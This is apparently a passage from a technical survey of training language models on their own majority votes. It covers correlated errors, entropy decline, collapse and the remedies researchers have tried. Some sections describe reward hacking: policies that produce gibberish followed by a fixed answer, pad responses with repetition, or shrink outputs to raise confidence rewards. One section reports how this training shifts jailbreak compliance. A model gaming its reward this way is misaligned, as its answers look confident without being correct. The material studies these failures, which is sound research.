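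*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two of the 71 models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For the 349 models on the second, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing weak voters with strong ones will therefore probably make the votes more accurate but less independent.

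Wrong answers are likely to match on multiple-choice questions, while open answers leave more room for them to differ. Liu asked four models from different families (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) to solve the same problems once each. All four gave the same wrong answer on none of the 60 AIME problems, on 3.0% of GPQA (six questions), and on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. On two of the six GPQA questions, the grader had misread a correct answer. On the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. For example, all four models calculated that a particle makes 2,500 revolutions in an accelerator, but the answer in the key is 3,536.

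Liu's error correlation was 0.47 between models from different families and 0.52 between models from the same family, compared with 0.68 between samples from a single model. By Kohli's formula, one response from each of four families is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, which is more than any number of samples from one model can provide. On AIME 2024, the four-model vote solved 70.0% of the problems, while a vote over 32 samples from Qwen3-235B solved 43.3%.

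Only part of that difference comes from variety. Qwen3-235B was a weak member of the panel on this test, since leaving it out raised the panel's accuracy to 77%. Liu also ran a fairer comparison, against the average result from resampling each of the four models. With four votes, the mixed panel was still 12.5 points ahead on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, however, its lead ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points for panels of two to four. The strong evidence for mixing models therefore comes only from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

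Panels of models that judge other work show the same dependence. Kohli had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if they voted independently. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, because the reference labels were majority opinions among 100 people and many items were ambiguous. The aggregation methods Kohli tried, including weighting the judges by accuracy, recovered at most 11% of the 22-point gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent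 to about 3.5 independent votes and found stronger dependence among the most accurate ones.

Lower correlation is also worth less than it sounds. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims. In their data, pairing models from different families lowered $\rho$ from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models have an error rate of 20%, this change reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. But if the model from the other family has an error rate of 25%, joint errors are back up to 9.5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured almost no benefit in practice. They read each model's verdict from its internal activations in two ways. With one, joint errors were 9.8% within families and 8.9%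 across them, and with the other, 8.4% and 8.9%. Someone choosing a second model for a vote should look at its accuracy before its family.

Pairwise correlations also understate how often an entire panel fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, and all of them were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. The pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The rate on programming problems was 7.9%. A vote can't choose a correct answer that no model gave, so these rates limit the accuracy of any panel of the same models. Grading errors may account for some of the failures, as they did in Liu's GPQA cases.

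A clear advantage of training on other models' votes is that the policy's own most common answer no longer automatically becomes its target. Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on their own responses, selected by the consensus of other models. This produced most of the improvement that correct answers gave. But if the other models are stronger than the policy, this resembles learning from a teacher, and the result is little evidence of how far a policy can improve by training on its own agreement. In either case, errors that the whole panel shares remain in the labels.

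Some shared errors about whether a claim is true can be caught without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both, they share an error. For models' text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. The same test would work on votes from a single policy, by posing a yes-or-no problem in both forms and discarding it if "yes" wins both votes. It can't catch a policy that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

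## How training strengthens a wrong majority

Suppose a policy gives the wrong answer 12 to the divisor problem in 40% of its responses and the correct answer 24 in 30%, with the rest scattered over other numbers. With enough samples, 12 wins the vote, and the update raises its share further.

### The optimum for a fixed majority

He and colleagues calculate how far one pseudo-label can move a policy. They start from the usual objective, which weighs reward against drift from a reference policy:

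$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes drift more costly. Now define a policy that reweights the reference by reward, with $Z(x)$ scaling the probabilities so that they sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting it turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Responses that end in the majority answer have a reward of 1 and gain a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, while all the others keep a factor of 1. If the majority answer has a share $p$ under the reference policy, its share $p^*$ at the optimum satisfies

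$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, whether or not the answer is correct. The table shows three rounds with $\beta = 1$, where the optimal policy from each round is the reference for the next.

| Round | 12 (wrong) | 24 (correct) | Chance that 24 appears in 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% | 94% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 79% |
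| 2 | 83% | 8% | 51% |
| 3 | 93% | 3.5% | 25% |

If the reference stayed at the starting policy, the optimum would remain at 64%. But a fixed reference protects the policy only when the penalty is very strong. At $\beta = 0.1$, the first optimum is already 99.99%, and Self-Rewarded Training used a penalty coefficient of only 0.001.

In practice, the majority answer's share grows gradually, because each gradient step covers only part of the distance to the optimum before the trainer takes a new vote. He et al. measured this by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts to keep the votes stable. Each problem's most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the responses. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps, reached 80% to 91% by step 20, and ended at 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

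### What the convergence theorem needs

He and colleagues also state a theorem about where training ends. It assumes that the majority answer stays the same throughout training and that its share rises at every step. Under these assumptions, the policy ends up giving only the initial majority answer, and the gap between that answer's share and 100% is multiplied by $e^{-1/\beta}$ at each step.

The two assumptions don't guarantee this. A share that goes from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on rises at every step but never passes 50%. The proof in the appendix actually uses a stronger assumption, that each update covers at least a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the distance to its optimum. The gap then does shrink to zero, but if every update covers exactly that fraction, the factor per step approaches

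$$1 - \eta\,(1 - e^{-1/\beta})$$

This factor equals the claimed $e^{-1/\beta}$ only if every update reaches its optimum. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for updates that cover a tenth of the distance. Even with full updates, the gap shrinks more slowly at first, by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41 in the table above. One line of the proof wrongly treats the final factor as an upper limit from the start, but the convergence result still holds.

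The stronger assumption is doubtful for GRPO near the end of training, because a unanimous group produces no update. When an answer has a 99% share, 92% of groups of eight are unanimous, so progress should slow as the answer's share grows. In the runs with 1,024 rollouts, where unanimous groups are much rarer, the gap shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step between steps 20 and 50, so a geometric decline describes those runs fairly well.

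*Co-RL* (2026) proves that, for votes over small groups with two possible answers, the expected update strengthens whichever answer the policy currently favours, even if that answer is wrong. An individual vote can still go to the other answer. How quickly the favoured answer gains strength is harder to establish.

### When two answers start close together

With only eight rollouts, the correct answer, 24, would win the first vote on the divisor problem about 37% of the time, assuming that the scattered answers never win. A few chance wins early in training could make it the majority answer permanently. The theorem excludes this possibility by assuming a stable majority.

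Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied such close starts on ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. They trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters to answer with a single letter, which let them calculate the exact probability of each answer. Most runs trained on one question until a letter reached 95% probability. When two answers start close together, sampling noise in the first few votes helps decide which one wins. The runner-up is more likely to win if the initial gap is small or the training steps are large. Once one answer has a clear lead, the reward widens it. Hwang and colleagues continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and none of the 1,792 answers that had reached 95% was later overtaken.

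Which answer wins also depends on the other questions in training. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of them, compared with 83% without shared training. A win by the runner-up helps only if the runner-up is correct. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions.

Hwang and colleagues could predict fairly well, from the probabilities and gradients before training, which answer would win. A trainer with a small labelling budget could use such predictions to find the questions whose outcome is still uncertain. However, the method has only been shown to work for single-letter answers, and long reasoning may behave differently.

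### Wrong answers on one problem, improvement on another

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes per problem. The reward was the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which measures the model's confidence, so the experiment tests self-reinforcement without a vote. On 22 problems, the model's greedy response, which always takes the most probable token, stayed right or stayed wrong while the model grew more confident. It changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct during training, so the reward already favored the right answer.

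Next, they trained on six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, again one at a time. They tested the model on two problems outside this set, and its answers to both went from wrong to right. But these were the same two problems whose answers had become correct in the first experiment. The model was evidently close to solving them, and almost any increase in confidence may have been enough to correct its answers.

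In a third experiment, which did use majority votes, He and colleagues selected 32 DAPO problems on which a wrong answer had won with more than 40% of 64 responses. One or two pseudo-labels were correct at a few early steps, and none were after step 100. The model's wrong answers to these problems kept getting more consistent, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved. This doesn't show that the model learned mathematics from wrong labels, because Qwen models improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues point out.

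Wilson and colleagues saw both effects in a run with Qwen3-4B-Base and 256 problems per batch. Before training, the majority was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. Apart from one duplicate and two near-duplicates, none of the 134 were used for training. After 20 steps, the majority had become correct on 13 of the 66, while 4.4% of the correct majorities had become wrong. On the training problems, however, wrong majorities gained votes, and the average consensus reward went from exceeding true accuracy by 0.09 to exceeding it by 0.15. In a run that rewarded correct answers instead, this gap stayed at 0.09 to 0.10, and maj@64 on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for the run trained on votes.

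Wrong labels are more likely to harm other problems when the errors have something in common. Wilson and colleagues took responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and flipped some of their correct rewards. Flipping 20% at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged. When they chose a similar share by response length, the cosine between the update and the correct one fell to 0.29 (1 means the same direction), and at about 30% it was negative. An isolated error on the divisor problem should therefore do little damage elsewhere, but a misconception that produces wrong majorities on many problems can make the policy worse overall.

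### How the correct answer disappears

Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through TTRL runs with three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They describe a *correct-answer extinction window*, an early period in which the correct answer still wins some votes before a wrong answer takes over. They tracked it with the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose winning answer changes from one step to the next.

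The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among the problems that got much worse or stayed wrong, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the final third of training. Some decline was inevitable because Lin and colleagues selected these problems for their bad outcomes, but the share of correct samples fell from 41.1% while the flip rate was high to 3.3% after it dropped. The flip rate stayed high for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and dropped earlier on the harder AIME problems.

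The correct answer disappears gradually. At first, either it or the wrong answer can win a vote. Each time the wrong answer wins, GRPO penalizes the correct responses, so fewer of them appear in the next group and the correct answer is less likely to win again. Eventually the policy hardly ever samples it. No reward rule can reinforce an answer that the policy doesn't sample, so the correct answer can then return only through updates on other problems. Lin and colleagues found that this rarely happens.

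A falling flip rate is not proof of failure. It also falls when the correct answer wins for good.

Lin and colleagues report that 21.6% of problems degraded during training while only 0.7% were learned, a ratio of 31 to 1. The definitions exaggerate this imbalance, because a problem counted as learned only if it started with under 15% correct responses and ended with at least 50%. They classed a problem that improved from 30% to 100% as "marginal stable".

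The figures for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 are also hard to reconcile. Lin and colleagues class 60.2% of the problems as degraded to some extent, yet pass@1 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Given the limits of their categories and the average drop they report, final accuracy should be no more than about 45%. The two results may come from different checkpoints or scoring methods. The other models degraded less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct degraded on 15.8% of the problems, and Qwen3-4B had 0.8% in the main degraded category.

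### Protecting the minority answer

Lin and colleagues' remedy, TTRL-Guard, tracks each problem's recent votes and changes the training in three ways:

- It gives a problem less weight while its winning answer keeps changing. The weight has to multiply the loss, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel a weight on the rewards.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes.
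- If a problem once had competing answers but one now dominates, it skips the update on that problem 70% of the time. It skips at most a quarter of the problems at each step.

None of these rules distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. In the divisor example, the second rule would protect 24 at first, when it averages nearly 10 of 32 votes. Once its share fell to 18%, 24 would average fewer than six votes and usually miss the threshold of eight.

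The table gives average pass@1 in percent over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

On MATH-500, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded problems from 60.2% to 28.0% for the Llama model and from 15.8% to 5.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The share of problems that stayed wrong throughout barely changed, so the method mostly preserves what the model could already do. Lin and colleagues expect it to work best when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%. They warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another, a practical problem when training without labels.

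### Harmful prompts in the training data

If training strengthens whatever the samples agree on, it could also strengthen a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by running TTRL on AMC problems mixed with either jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model answer harmful requests, or 50 ordinary instructions. A separate safety model judged the responses to held-out jailbreak prompts. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on one collection, JailbreakV-28k.

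| Model | Before training | AMC only | AMC and jailbreaks | AMC and ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 27 | 24 | 5 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 22 | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4–5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Training on jailbreak prompts usually made the models safer. Across three sets of jailbreak prompts and five models, the rate of harmful responses fell in 13 of 15 cases, stayed the same in one, and rose from 82% to 94% in the other.

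Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whichever behaviour dominates at the start, but their results only partly support this. In three cases, most responses were harmful before training. The share of harmful responses rose to 94% in one case, barely changed in another (90% to 88%), and fell from 74% to 0% in the third.

The paper also gives a better explanation, which is that the trainer takes the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end alike and so count as one answer, while harmful responses end in many different ways. Refusals can therefore win the vote even when they are in the minority. This explanation remains tentative because a preliminary test with a different extraction rule gave mixed results.

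Training on the ordinary instructions had the opposite effect, raising the rate of harmful responses in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more compliant in general. A trainer should therefore test whether a model still refuses harmful requests after training, even if the training data contain nothing harmful.

Adding jailbreak prompts also reduced mathematical accuracy. In all 15 cases, the model scored 1.5 to 14 points lower on AMC than after training on AMC alone, even though Khattar and colleagues ran more steps to make up for the extra prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell to 0% in one case, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct often gave the stock answer 0. In a test on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a simple filter that gave no reward when the most common answer wasn't a number prevented both the loss of accuracy and the change in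 refusals. The filter failed when each prompt combined a jailbreak request with an AMC problem, because the most common answer was still a number.

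## How entropy and variety fall during training

A policy trained on its own votes gives fewer different answers to each problem as training continues. The way GRPO computes advantages explains both this decline and why it slows near the end.

### Advantages as agreement grows

Let $v$ be the share of a group's rollouts that gave the winning answer. Their reward is 1 and everyone else's is 0, so the mean reward is $v$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. The advantages are then

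$$A_{\text{agree}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}}, \qquad A_{\text{dissent}} = -\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}$$

For a group of 16:

| Rollouts that agree | Advantage of each | Advantage of each dissenter | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.87 |
| 14 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0 | none left | 0 |

If a single rollout disagrees with all the others, it gets an advantage of −3.87, even if it is the only one with the correct answer. In the last row, the standard deviation is zero, but implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero.

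Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, derive the same two formulas and conclude that the penalty for dissent grows without limit as $v$ approaches 1. In a group of fixed size, however, the penalty is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$, reached when all but one of the rollouts agree and $v = (G-1)/G$. This maximum is 2.65 for the groups of eight that they trained with, 3.87 for 16 and 7.94 for 64. If the last rollout agrees too, there is no penalty.

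The average size of the advantages is $2\sqrt{v(1-v)}$, which shrinks as agreement grows. Hwang and colleagues' formula for single-token answers shows the same decline. Under GRPO, the push on the leading answer's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. This is 0.5 in an evenly split group, but it averages 0.037 over groups of 16 when the policy gives the leading answer 99% of the time, because most of those groups are unanimous. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would give 0.010. At the same learning rate, GRPO therefore removes the last minority answers almost four times as fast as RLOO, though both slow down as agreement grows.

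All of this concerns variety between answers. Variety among the solutions that reach the winning answer could in principle survive, because they all get the same advantage. These solutions keep their relative probabilities in the theoretical limit that He and colleagues derive, but probably not under real gradient steps. In Hwang and colleagues' formula, the push on an answer is also proportional to how often it was sampled. If the same holds for whole solutions, and both a factorization and a list of divisors reach 24, a factorization that makes up 40% of the rollouts gets twice the push of a list of divisors that makes up 20%, so its lead widens.

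### One answer after random text

The total entropy of a response splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{working} \mid \text{answer})$$

The second part measures how much the text varies among responses with the same answer. A consensus reward depends only on the final answer, so it directly penalizes only the first part.

A policy can have high token entropy and low answer entropy, or the reverse. Suppose a policy writes 100 tokens of working, choosing each with equal probability from four options, and then always answers "1". Its token entropy over the working averages 2 bits per token, its answer entropy is 0, and it earns the full reward. Another policy could write the same 500 tokens every time except for one, which makes the answer 12 or 24 with equal probability. Its token entropy averages only 0.002 bits per token, but its answer entropy is 1 bit.

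This separation helps explain how a run can end with the policy writing nearly random text followed by the same answer every time, as Shafayat and colleagues observed. As long as the answer depends on the working, a slip in the working can change the answer and lose the rollout its reward. A policy that gives the same answer whatever it has written avoids this risk. The working then has no effect on the reward, so updates can make it incoherent without lowering the reward. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference policy limits this, and that penalty is often very weak.

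Counting the different answers to each problem directly measures variety between answers. When Chen, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on majority votes, the count quickly fell until one answer dominated. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that the count also fell steadily with majority voting but stayed much higher when the reward came from correct answers.

### Why votes lower entropy faster than correct answers

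He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems twice, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on correct answers. The policy's entropy fell faster with majority votes. He et al. call this measure "actor entropy", which in common training software means average token entropy.

A small example suggests why. Suppose that at one point in the divisor problem, the policy has a 90% chance of choosing a token that leads to 12 and a 10% chance of choosing one that leads to 24. The entropy of this choice is 0.47 bits. A majority vote for 12 reinforces the first token and penalizes the second, which lowers the entropy. Rewarding the correct answer, 24, raises the entropy until the two tokens are equally likely, at 1 bit, and then lowers it.

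*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to estimate how an update on a single token changes entropy. When the policy chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, reinforcing the 90% token lowers entropy by about 0.06 bits per unit of learning rate times advantage, while reinforcing the 10% token raises it by about 0.51 bits. Penalizing either token has the opposite effect. Majority voting tends to reward the policy's likely choices, whereas a reward for correct answers sometimes reinforces unlikely ones.

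The formula also weakens Chen, Fu and colleagues' argument that large penalties for dissenting responses must reduce token entropy. Most tokens in a dissenting response are likely ones, and penalizing those raises entropy. The penalties lower it only at the unlikely tokens, such as the one that led to 24.

A second reason probably applies to hard problems. If no rollout is correct, a reward for correct answers gives every rollout 0, so the policy gets no signal from that problem. A majority-vote reward still favors the most common wrong answer, which concentrates the policy on it.

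### Five rewards and three ways to fail

Majority voting is one of several rewards that don't require known correct answers. The others that He and colleagues tested measure the model's confidence in its own text. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five such rewards and tuned the settings separately for each.

| Reward | Score of a response | How the run failed |
|---|---|---|
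| Majority vote | 1 if its answer wins the vote, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | How far the next-token distributions are from uniform, on average | Gradual decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of its tokens | Very short outputs |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log-probability of its tokens | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Average token entropy, with a minus sign | Repetition |

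The first two were the most stable. Their accuracy declined slowly, and neither run collapsed within one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that voting avoids the faults of the other rewards because it compares answers and ignores individual tokens.

The probability reward favours short outputs because every extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens scores 0.00004. The model became more confident, but its answers were too short to be useful.

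Averaging over tokens removes this penalty on length but lets the policy raise its reward by adding predictable text. If a 50-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 450 tokens of predictable repetition, at −0.01 each, raises the average to −0.06 without improving the solution. Both entropy rewards led to this kind of repetition.

Rewarding the average log-probability would probably replace the length problem of the probability reward with repetition. He and colleagues suggest that this average would probably fix the length problem, but it is the same reward that they list as trajectory-level entropy, and the run with that reward failed through repetition.

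### Losses measured in mathematics

In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on majority votes reduces variety. They used TTRL's usual 64 votes and 32 training responses, and allowed responses of up to 12,288 tokens. The table shows pass@1 / pass@16 in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on MATH training set | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME 2024 |
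|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67.4 / 89.6 | 75.4 / 86.9 | 79.3 / 83.2 | 73.8 / 84.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 / 32.4 | 12.1 / 23.2 | 10.0 / 28.0 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 5.5 / 30.0 | 6.8 / 28.6 | 7.2 / 29.9 | 4.6 / 18.5 |
| AMC | 39.3 / 75.2 | 42.5 / 75.2 | 47.6 / 72.0 | 43.6 / 65.8 |
| GPQA | 34.4 / 85.6 | 36.5 / 81.4 | 36.2 / 75.9 | 35.1 / 73.5 |

Pass@1 rose in 13 of the 15 comparisons with the untrained model, while pass@16 fell in 14 and stayed the same in one. Xu and colleagues found the same trade-off on coding tasks.

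The clearest case is the model trained and tested on AIME 2024, whose pass@1 and pass@16 are both 16.7%. The two can be equal only if the model solves each problem either every time or never, so it solved only five of the 30 problems, and solved those on every attempt. Before training, it solved about 10 of the 30 at least once in 16 attempts.

GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would give a pass@16 of 99%. Part of the fall in the GPQA row may therefore only mean that the model spread its guesses over fewer options.

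The losses also depend on the model. After Qwen3-8B-Base trained on MATH-500, its pass@16 rose slightly on all four mathematics benchmarks (from 30.8% to 34.3% on AIME 2025, for example) and fell only on GPQA. The same training lowered pass@16 on all five benchmarks for OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, which is from a different family. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, improved from 80.8% to 86.2% in pass@16 on AIME 2024 when it trained on those problems, but the run lasted only 30 steps, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as a quick check.

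Among problems where the majority was wrong, they also measured the share with at least one correct response. With Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, this share fell from 46.6% to 34.4% over 180 steps. Some of the fall could happen without any loss of variety, because a problem leaves the count when its correct minority becomes the majority, and the harder problems remain. But a variant of the method that also rewards novel reasoning kept the share near 50% even though its majorities improved too, so the loss of correct alternatives is probably real.

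The size of the drop in pass@16 on MATH-500 itself is less certain. In the same analysis it fell only from 88.3% to 88.0%, whereas the main results show a fall from 89.6% to 83.2%. The two sets of figures may come from different checkpoints or runs.

In Zhou and colleagues' runs, response length fell sharply at the start along with token entropy, and both stayed low. Between steps 40 and 105 of the MATH-500 run, the average response shrank further, from 524 to 488 tokens. But shorter responses aren't always a bad sign. When Zuo and colleagues trained on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately, responses got shorter at all five levels while accuracy rose.

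### Does low entropy cause the failure?

A model that always answers correctly has an answer entropy of zero, so low entropy isn't harmful in itself. Researchers disagree about whether falling entropy makes training go wrong or only occurs alongside the problem.

Some evidence suggests that the fall in entropy does harm. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models trained with verifiable rewards give less varied responses when their entropy is lower, and that their confidence is a worse guide to their accuracy. Both effects would hurt a method that relies on votes. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the majority vote on AIME 2025 improved early and then levelled off, whereas it kept improving in the variant that preserved variety. But that variant changed three parts of the training at once, so its success can't be credited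 to higher entropy alone.

He et al. argue that low entropy is a consequence of sharpening. An earlier explanation was that the decline occurs because training suppresses uncertain transitional words, such as those that start a new line of reasoning. But if high entropy protected reasoning, they reason, models that start with more of it should do better. They tested this with majority voting on two pairs of models, one Qwen and one Llama. In each pair, the base model started with higher entropy than its fine-tuned relative, yet its rewards were less accurate and it failed sooner.

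This comparison shows that entropy at the start of training poorly predicts which model will fail. It is weaker evidence about what happens within a run, because fine-tuning changes much more than entropy. A model could start with low entropy and still be harmed by losing more of it.

Token entropy stayed high throughout Zuo and colleagues' failed AIME runs, which is further evidence that high entropy does not prevent failure. These runs may have failed in a different way, with the policy never settling on any answer.

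YSS and colleagues changed the entropy directly rather than relying on correlations. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with ordinary verifiable rewards in settings known to collapse. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the reward collapsed just as token entropy rose sharply. When they used their formula to discard the token updates that would raise entropy most, all four runs stayed stable throughout training. When they also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, the runs collapsed earlier than with no filter. With Gemma3-4B on MATH-500, for example, collapse came after about 250 steps instead of 500.

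In these runs, rising token entropy contributed to the failure, whereas the usual worry about majority votes is that entropy falls. The result may not carry over to majority votes, because YSS and colleagues didn't test vote-based rewards and made four updates on each batch of rollouts, so the later updates used samples from an outdated policy. Their filter could also hinder learning from votes. If a correct minority answer happens to win a vote, reinforcing its unlikely tokens raises entropy, so the filter would tend to discard the updates that could help that answer become the majority.

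## Why long training on many problems ends in collapse

In the single-problem theorem of He and colleagues, a policy settles on its first majority answer. If this happened on every problem, the policy would usually become more accurate, because maj@n tends to exceed pass@1. Yet long runs on large training sets often end with accuracy far below the starting model's and the consensus reward near its maximum. Researchers call this state *collapse*.

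*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) uses "collapse" more narrowly, to mean that the policy has concentrated on its majority answer to a single problem, and works out how much exploration would prevent this. A policy can collapse in this sense on every problem and still answer most of them correctly.

### The same answer to every problem

The clearest case of lost accuracy is Shafayat and colleagues' run of Self-Rewarded Training on the DAPO problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. The consensus reward then jumped, the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply, and accuracy fell. By step 1,200, the model answered "1" to every prompt. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote only the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

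Training with correct answers on the same problems kept improving accuracy past this point, so long training alone doesn't explain the fall. Repetition doesn't explain it either, because 1,200 steps at 16 problems per step is only slightly more than one pass through the data. On the 12,000 easier MATH problems, accuracy held up for longer but also collapsed, after more than two passes.

### Tuning delays the decline

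He and colleagues tested whether better settings would prevent collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, with 64 problems per step and 8 rollouts per problem, and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early in training, rewarding the majority answer worked at least as well as rewarding the correct answer. Later, the consensus reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

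They then varied four settings one at a time. One pass through the data takes about 270 steps.

| Setting | Effect on majority-vote training |
|---|---|
| Rollouts per problem | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 with 16; stable for the whole pass with 8 or fewer |
| Problems per update | Collapse within 20 steps with 1; most stable with all 64 |
| Sampling temperature | Unstable label accuracy at 0.6 and 0.8; longer stability but a lower peak at 1.2; best balance at 1.0 |
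| KL penalty | A coefficient of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |

He and colleagues suggest that more rollouts bring collapse sooner because a larger vote strengthens the majority signal, so the policy converges faster.

The effect of update size is harder to interpret. When the trainer updates on one problem at a time, each step contains 64 updates, so 20 steps contain 1,280. He et al. attribute the effect to rewards that no longer match the current policy, but the number of updates may also contribute.

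Finally, He et al. combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. This run also collapsed, after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. They suggest that the cause is a fundamental limitation and not an engineering problem. Their evidence makes this plausible but doesn't prove that collapse is inevitable. They report that *nearly* all settings declined, and some were still stable when their single pass ended. The longer run used only one small model and one dataset.

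Step counts from different studies are not directly comparable. In 1,000 steps, He and colleagues drew about 64,000 problems, whereas accuracy in Shafayat and colleagues' run peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems.

In another experiment, accuracy collapsed even though the trainer never took a new vote. He and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and made 1,024 updates, each on one problem. The consensus reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero. They take this to confirm that the policy can reach the optimum for a fixed reward. But at that optimum the model gives each training problem its first majority answer, which doesn't explain why it could no longer solve any test problem. Training must also have changed its behaviour on other problems, perhaps because almost all of the updates used responses from an outdated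 policy.

### How the number of problems matters

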